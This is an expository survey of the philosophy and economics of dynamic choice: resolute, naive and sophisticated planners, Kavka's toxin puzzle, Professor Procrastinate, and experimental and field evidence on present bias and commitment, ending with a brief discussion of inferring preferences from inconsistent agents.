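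McClennen replies that a past decision can give someone a reason to act, not just another preference. People can see that their habit of reconsidering keeps them from an outcome they want, which gives them a reason to drop it. They then act as if they valued carrying out plans for its own sake, though they value the plans for what they achieve. David Gauthier, who also defends resoluteness, argues similarly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he and McClennen both assess whole ways of deliberating rather than single acts. On their view, a rational person deliberates in whichever way serves their concerns best overall, even when it leads them to do something that serves those concerns less well at the time.

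Michael Bratman starts from the fact that people need plans to achieve anything complicated. He thinks there is rational pressure to stick to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it, and that a planner should also consider how they will see things at the end (his no-regret condition). Someone saving for retirement may prefer to spend the money every payday, but if they keep giving in, they will regret it when they retire, so they should keep to the plan. Bratman allows exceptions because regret can be misguided. In later work he has moved some way towards the critics and suggests that when reason favours the plan, there may be rational pressure to change the preference itself.

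Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that such cases require resoluteness. Someone surfing the web instead of writing a memo has to stop in time to finish the memo, but they needn't stop at a moment they chose in advance.

McClennen raises a more practical objection in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), which is that perhaps nobody can carry out a resolution against their later preference. Trying to be resolute would then lead to the same result as being naive. McClennen answers in 1993 that theorists already expect naive people to become sophisticated once they see what they lose by being naive, and that the step from sophisticated to resolute is "strictly parallel". The parallel seems doubtful, because Ulysses can become sophisticated just by thinking differently before he sails, while he is calm, but to be resolute he also has to act differently while he can hear the song. McClennen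 concedes that the case for resoluteness weakens when people doubt their own capacity to choose rationally.

As a rough rule, if the ropes lower his payoff by 2, Ulysses should rely on his resolve only if he is more than 80% sure he will keep it. A person who makes a resolution without estimating $p$ is still choosing naively.

### The toxin puzzle

The hardest puzzle for resoluteness is one that Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A billionaire offers you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If at midnight tonight you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon, you will get a million dollars tomorrow morning. You don't have to drink it to be paid, and you may not hire a hypnotist or arrange a penalty for backing out.

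Most people would drink the toxin for a million dollars. But by the afternoon you either have the money or you don't, and drinking will only make you ill. If you can see that you won't drink it, you presumably can't intend to, so a sophisticated chooser gets nothing. A naive chooser might do best, because someone who never asks whether they will follow through could sincerely intend to drink, collect the money, and then not drink.

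Gauthier and McClennen accept that a rational person would drink the toxin. Someone whose way of deliberating lets them keep to such a plan ends up a million dollars richer and ill for a day, which is better than being healthy and no richer. Many people find this conclusion absurd, and Bratman's no-regret condition helps explain why. The retirement saver who gives in has something to regret at the end, but the person who takes the million and pours the toxin away doesn't. That looks like a good reason to treat the two cases differently, but doing so means giving up the simple argument that a way of deliberating is rational because it leaves people better off.

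### Does any of this apply to Ulysses?

The Stanford Encyclopedia excludes Ulysses because, like the addict, he undergoes a change in what he wants. McClennen meant his 1990 defence of resoluteness for people who evaluate options in ways that conflict with expected utility theory, as *Connections* (1990), his book's chapter on other theories, explains. The person in the draw is one of these people. They want money both before and after the draw, so they can recognise the earlier plan as a good way to get it. An enchanted Ulysses no longer cares about Ithaca as he did, so it is less clear why he should defer to his earlier self.

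In 1993 McClennen distinguished two readings of the Ulysses story. If the song overwhelms Ulysses's will, as a physically addictive drug might, the ropes are a sensible precaution and resoluteness wouldn't help. But the song may stand for the ordinary habit of reassessing a plan at every step by whatever matters most at that moment. McClennen, the main defender of resoluteness, recommends it only for people with that habit, although their preferences may shift over time too.

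### Professor Procrastinate

In 1986, the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described a case in which nothing overwhelms the person's will. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person to review it and has the time. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write the review, although he could. If he declines, someone less qualified will write it. On the same numbers as before, accepting and writing is worth 10, declining is worth 5, and accepting and not writing is worth 0.

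Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, say he should decline, because what would actually happen if he accepted is worth 0. Possibilists say he should accept, because accepting is part of the best thing he can do, and his own laziness doesn't excuse him from doing it. One objection to actualism is that it seems to let people escape a duty by being disposed to neglect it. The problem for possibilism is that if the professor follows its advice to accept and then behaves as expected, nobody reviews the book.

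Jackson and Pargetter also hold that he ought to accept and write. This is consistent with their view that he ought to decline, because the two verdicts compare different options. Accepting and writing is better than any other complete course of action open to him, but declining is better than accepting, given what he would do if he accepted.

The actualist reasons like a sophisticated chooser. The possibilist isn't necessarily naive, since they may know that the professor won't write the review and still think he ought to accept. A naive professor would also accept, but only because he hadn't asked himself whether he would write it. Many possibilists add that *if* he isn't going to write the review, he ought to decline. The two sides then agree about what he should do given that he won't write it, but disagree about whether he does anything wrong by declining.

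## How common is naive choice, and how can it be detected?

Estimates of how many people choose naively range from about one in eight to more than half, partly because researchers can't observe naivety directly. *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2023) points out that people's actions don't reveal the plans they abandoned. Someone who took Hammond's drug and became addicted may have been naive, but they may also have given themselves a 60% chance of stopping and been unlucky, learned something new, or meant to continue all along.

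Even long spending records can't always distinguish naive savers from sophisticated ones. With logarithmic utility, for example, both spend exactly the same amounts. A researcher therefore also needs evidence of what people expected, such as a forecast or the price they would pay to restrict their own choices. This evidence usually has to come from many cases. If one person forecasts a 60% chance of quitting a habit and fails, that is very weak evidence of naivety, but if a hundred people give that forecast and only thirty quit, the group was too optimistic.

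Asking people to forecast their own behavior also has problems. If nothing depends on the answer, they have no reason to answer carefully, and the question may prompt them to make a plan they would not otherwise have made. If the researcher pays for accuracy, the payment gives people an incentive to make their forecast come true. For example, someone who predicts that they will do 40 tasks, and will earn \$50 if they are right, has an added incentive to do 40 tasks.

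### Two laboratory studies that disagree

One way around this is to ask people what a decision tree is worth to them before they enter it. In *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (2007; journal version 2009), Hey and Lotito had 50 students at the University of York bid for 12 trees and then make the choices in them. One tree had the same structure as McClennen's ticket example. The student could take a ticket with a 25% chance of £31 and a 75% chance of £1, or enter a draw with a 25% chance of reaching a second choice, between a sure £30 and an 80% chance of £50.

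A student may prefer the gamble beforehand but prefer the sure £30 on reaching the second choice. If they are naive or resolute, they bid what the plan to gamble is worth to them, while a sophisticated student bids only what the best plan they will follow is worth. So a student who bids as if they will gamble and then takes the £30 looks naive.

Hey and Lotito note that people who face the same question twice give different answers roughly 25–35% of the time. They therefore fitted a model to each student's 12 choices and 12 bids and checked which type fitted best. The model allowed for random error and for people who give too much or too little weight to some probabilities. They labelled 25 students naive, 20 resolute and 5 sophisticated. The types differ only for people who depart from expected utility theory, since nobody else wants to abandon a plan in these trees. Among the 28 students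 who clearly departed from it, 15 were labelled naive, 12 resolute and 1 sophisticated.

Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, used a different task with 71 people in Rome. Each person split €40 between "left" and "right", and kept only the money on the side picked by a random draw. They then split that money in the same way, and again kept only what was on the side picked by a second draw. They did this 27 times with different probabilities, and were paid for one round.

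Hey and Panaccione worked out what each type would do under one set of unorthodox risk preferences. Suppose left has a 60% chance at every stage. The naive and the resolute person both put €25.55 on left, planning to put €18.33 of it on left again. If left comes up, the resolute person follows this plan, but the naive person now prefers an even split of about €12.78 each way. The sophisticated person foresees the even split and puts only €20 on left at first.

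A fourth type treats the first draw as if it were the last. Hey and Panaccione use the word "myopic" only for this type.

| | Hey and Lotito | Hey and Panaccione |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 71 |
| Data from each person | 12 choices, 12 bids | 27 two-stage splits |
| Naive | 50% | 13% |
| Treats the first draw as the last | not included | 10% |
| Resolute | 40% | 55% |
| Sophisticated | 10% | 23% |

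(The conclusion of Hey and Panaccione's paper swaps the 13% and the 10%.)

Chance differences in who took part probably don't explain the gap. With 50 people, a 95% confidence interval around 50% runs from about 36% to 64%. Even if we count the fourth type as naive, the share in Rome is 23%, with a 95% interval from about 13% to 32%.

The bids may explain some of it, since nobody in Rome made any. A student who overbids for any reason, perhaps to win the auction, looks like someone who expects to carry out the best plan. If they then take the sure money, the model is likely to classify them as naive.

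Practice is a less promising explanation. Hey and Lotito gave students 15 minutes to rehearse each set of four trees, and suspected that the practice made them more resolute. The people in Rome only had to wait 45 seconds before confirming their first split, yet more of them were resolute.

The classifications are also uncertain. For 35 of the 71 people in Rome, no type fitted significantly better than all the others at the 5% level. Of the other 36, 61% were classified as resolute and 6% as naive.

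In a third experiment, Georgalos studied people who care whether they know the probabilities they face, and found that most were sophisticated, a few were naive and very few were resolute. The most common type was therefore different in each of the three experiments. Incentives may also matter a little, since Caferra, Hey and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, found slightly more of the fourth type when nothing was at stake.

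All these experiments concern attitudes to risk, and sticking to a plan in them takes very little willpower, so a high share of resolute people in a laboratory in Rome is weak evidence that people can resist temptations such as cigarettes.

### Paying not to go to the gym

For temptation, the best-known field evidence is DellaVigna and Malmendier's *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), which followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs over three years. At two of the clubs, people could pay a monthly fee of \$70 to \$85 or buy a ten-visit pass for \$100. Members who paid the full monthly fee went an average of 4.4 times a month in their first six months, so each visit cost them about \$17, compared with \$10 on the pass. Four in five would have saved money by paying per visit. Over a whole membership, the average loss was \$614 out of \$1,423 spent.

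This alone doesn't prove naivety, because a sophisticated person might choose the flat fee on purpose. It makes each extra visit free, which gives their lazier future self less of an excuse. But that doesn't explain as well what happened when people stopped going. Monthly members let an average of 2.3 full months pass between their last visit and the end of their membership, at a cost of \$187. They were also 17% more likely than annual members to remain enrolled after a year, even though they had paid extra for the right to leave at any time.

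Procrastination is a good example. Suppose cancelling a membership with a \$70 monthly fee takes \$10 worth of effort, and each day of delay wastes \$2.33 (the fee spread over 30 days). Someone with present bias $\beta$ compares 10 today with $\beta(10+2.33)$ tomorrow, so they prefer to wait if $\beta$ is below about 0.81. A naive person below that threshold makes the same comparison every morning and pays for months. A sophisticated person with $\beta=0.7$ would not accept a two-day delay, because $0.7\times14.66$ is more than 10.

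DellaVigna and Malmendier also surveyed 48 people in a shopping mall, and those who belonged to a gym expected to go 9.5 times in the next month. The members in the club records went 4.2 times a month. The gap suggests naivety, but the forecasts and the visits come from different people.

Members may instead have overestimated how efficiently they would fit exercise into their week, a mistake about their schedule rather than their self-control. Forgetting to cancel could explain the delays, and a pushy salesperson could explain most of the pattern, but neither would explain the inflated forecasts. Some kind of overconfidence seems likely, but we can't tell from the gym records how much of it concerns present bias.

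People seem to act on what they have learned from experience when a contract ends and forces a decision, but much less when doing nothing keeps the payments going. Annual members paid about \$15 a visit in their first year. Those who stayed for a second year went more often and paid about \$11 a visit, mostly because infrequent visitors had let their contracts lapse. Monthly members, whose payments continued unless they cancelled, paid more per visit over time if they stayed.

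### How much of their own bias do people foresee?

A person can also be partially naive, which means they know that they procrastinate but underestimate how badly. Economists write $\hat\beta$ for the present bias a person expects to have later (Le Yaouanq, 2015, *Anticipating preference reversals*). A sophisticated person has $\hat\beta=\beta$, a fully naive one has $\hat\beta=1$, and a partially naive one has $\hat\beta$ between $\beta$ and 1.

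To estimate both numbers, researchers can offer people unpleasant work. Suppose someone earns $w$ per task, payable later, and doing $e$ tasks costs them $e^2/2$ in effort. With $\delta=1$:

- Choosing well in advance, they maximise $\beta(we-e^2/2)$, so they want to do $e=w$ tasks.
- Choosing on the day, they maximise $\beta we-e^2/2$, because only the effort is immediate, so they do $e=\beta w$.
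- Predicting what they will choose on the day, they answer $e=\hat\beta w$.

If $w=40$, $\beta=0.8$ and $\hat\beta=0.9$, they want to do 40 tasks, predict 36 and do 32. The share of their bias that they foresee is

$$\frac{1-\hat\beta}{1-\beta}=\frac{0.1}{0.2}=50\%.$$

*An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) reports an experiment of this kind with 100 people over seven weeks. Participants chose 10–12% fewer transcription tasks when they had to start immediately than when the work was for a later date. Augenblick and Rabin estimated $\beta$ at 0.83. The drop in tasks needn't equal $1-\beta$, since it also depends on how steeply the cost of effort rises. They estimated that participants foresaw at most 24% of their bias, which puts $\hat\beta$ at about 0.96 or higher, close to the value of 1 that represents complete naivety.

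Participants in an experiment by Fedyk showed virtually no awareness of their own present bias but expected it in other people. This looks more like overconfidence about themselves than ignorance of how temptation works.

The 115 people who completed a newer three-day online experiment appeared less naive. They took on 4.17 more tasks for future days than for the present day, and their predictions implied a gap of 3.09, so they foresaw about three quarters of the difference. Estimates of $\beta$ for effort ranged from 0.70 to 0.79, and estimates of $\hat\beta$ ranged from 0.80 to 0.88.

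This result may be so far from Augenblick and Rabin's because people find it easier to predict how they will feel tomorrow than how they will feel in a few weeks. Augenblick and Rabin's method also assumes that people are equally biased about money and effort, while the newer experiment drops that assumption. This can't account for the difference, because imposing the assumption on the newer data makes participants look *more* sophisticated.

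Fatigue and a preference for certainty can also distort these estimates. Augenblick and Rabin found that people wanted to do 4–12% fewer tasks when asked just after working than when asked just before, so a tired person's low forecast could be mistaken for self-knowledge. Reddinger (2025) found much stronger present bias when the immediate consequence was certain, so some apparent impatience may really be a preference for certainty. An error in $\beta$ also distorts the estimated share of the bias that people foresee.

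### Does buying commitment show foresight?

When people sacrifice something to restrict their own future choices, economists have often treated this as conclusive evidence that they are time-inconsistent and know it. The reasoning is that fully naive people expect to follow their plans, so they would see no need for the restriction.

Carrera and colleagues (2022) tested this reasoning by offering people commitment contracts to go to the gym more often and also contracts to go less often. About half of those who took the first kind also took the second. A single self-control problem seems unable to justify both, so some people probably misjudged what the contracts were worth to them or felt some pressure to say yes. Carrera and colleagues also gave some participants information that made them more aware of their time inconsistency, which reduced demand for the contracts.

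That last result is less strange than it sounds. Suppose a gym visit is worth 20 to someone in the long run, they would go with probability 0.3 if left alone, and a contract fines them 30 for staying at home. Without the contract they expect $0.3\times20=6$. With it, if they go with probability $q$, they expect

$$20q-30(1-q)=50q-30.$$

Someone who thinks the fine will raise $q$ to 0.9 values the contract at 15 and signs. If they knew $q$ would be only 0.7, they would value it at 5 and decline. So a partially naive person may buy commitment because they overestimate how well it will work. Declining is also ambiguous, because people have good reasons to keep their options open, as Strotz observed.

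Finding the exact terms on which someone would give up control is more informative. Le Yaouanq did this with memory instead of temptation. Participants could win a prize on each of ten days, but only if they remembered to log in to a website. Beforehand, Le Yaouanq found what chance of receiving the prize without having to log in each person considered as good as this arrangement. Someone who considers a 90% chance equally good but logs in on seven days out of ten has overestimated themselves by 20 percentage points. By this measure, 56% of participants were naive, 29% were sophisticated and 15% were too pessimistic. Most were at least partly aware that they would forget.

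Having to log in should lower $\kappa$ and make people look pessimistic, so it can't have produced the naive majority. Still, people may be better or worse at predicting that they will forget than at predicting that they will give in.

### Inferring what a naive person wants

Someone who watches a naive person can also get that person's preferences wrong. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) studied this problem in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, an early paper on how machines might learn what people value. In their example, someone sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A program that assumes people plan well but make random errors will tend to infer that they like best whatever they choose most often. Evans and colleagues' program also allows for the possibility that the person is naive, or is sophisticated and takes a longer route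 to avoid the shop. When someone chose doughnuts twice and the café once, with a detour, the program gave a 59% probability that they preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. But many combinations of preferences and biases fit the same behaviour. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that favouring the simplest explanation doesn't settle which combination is right, so a program needs some further assumption about how people plan.
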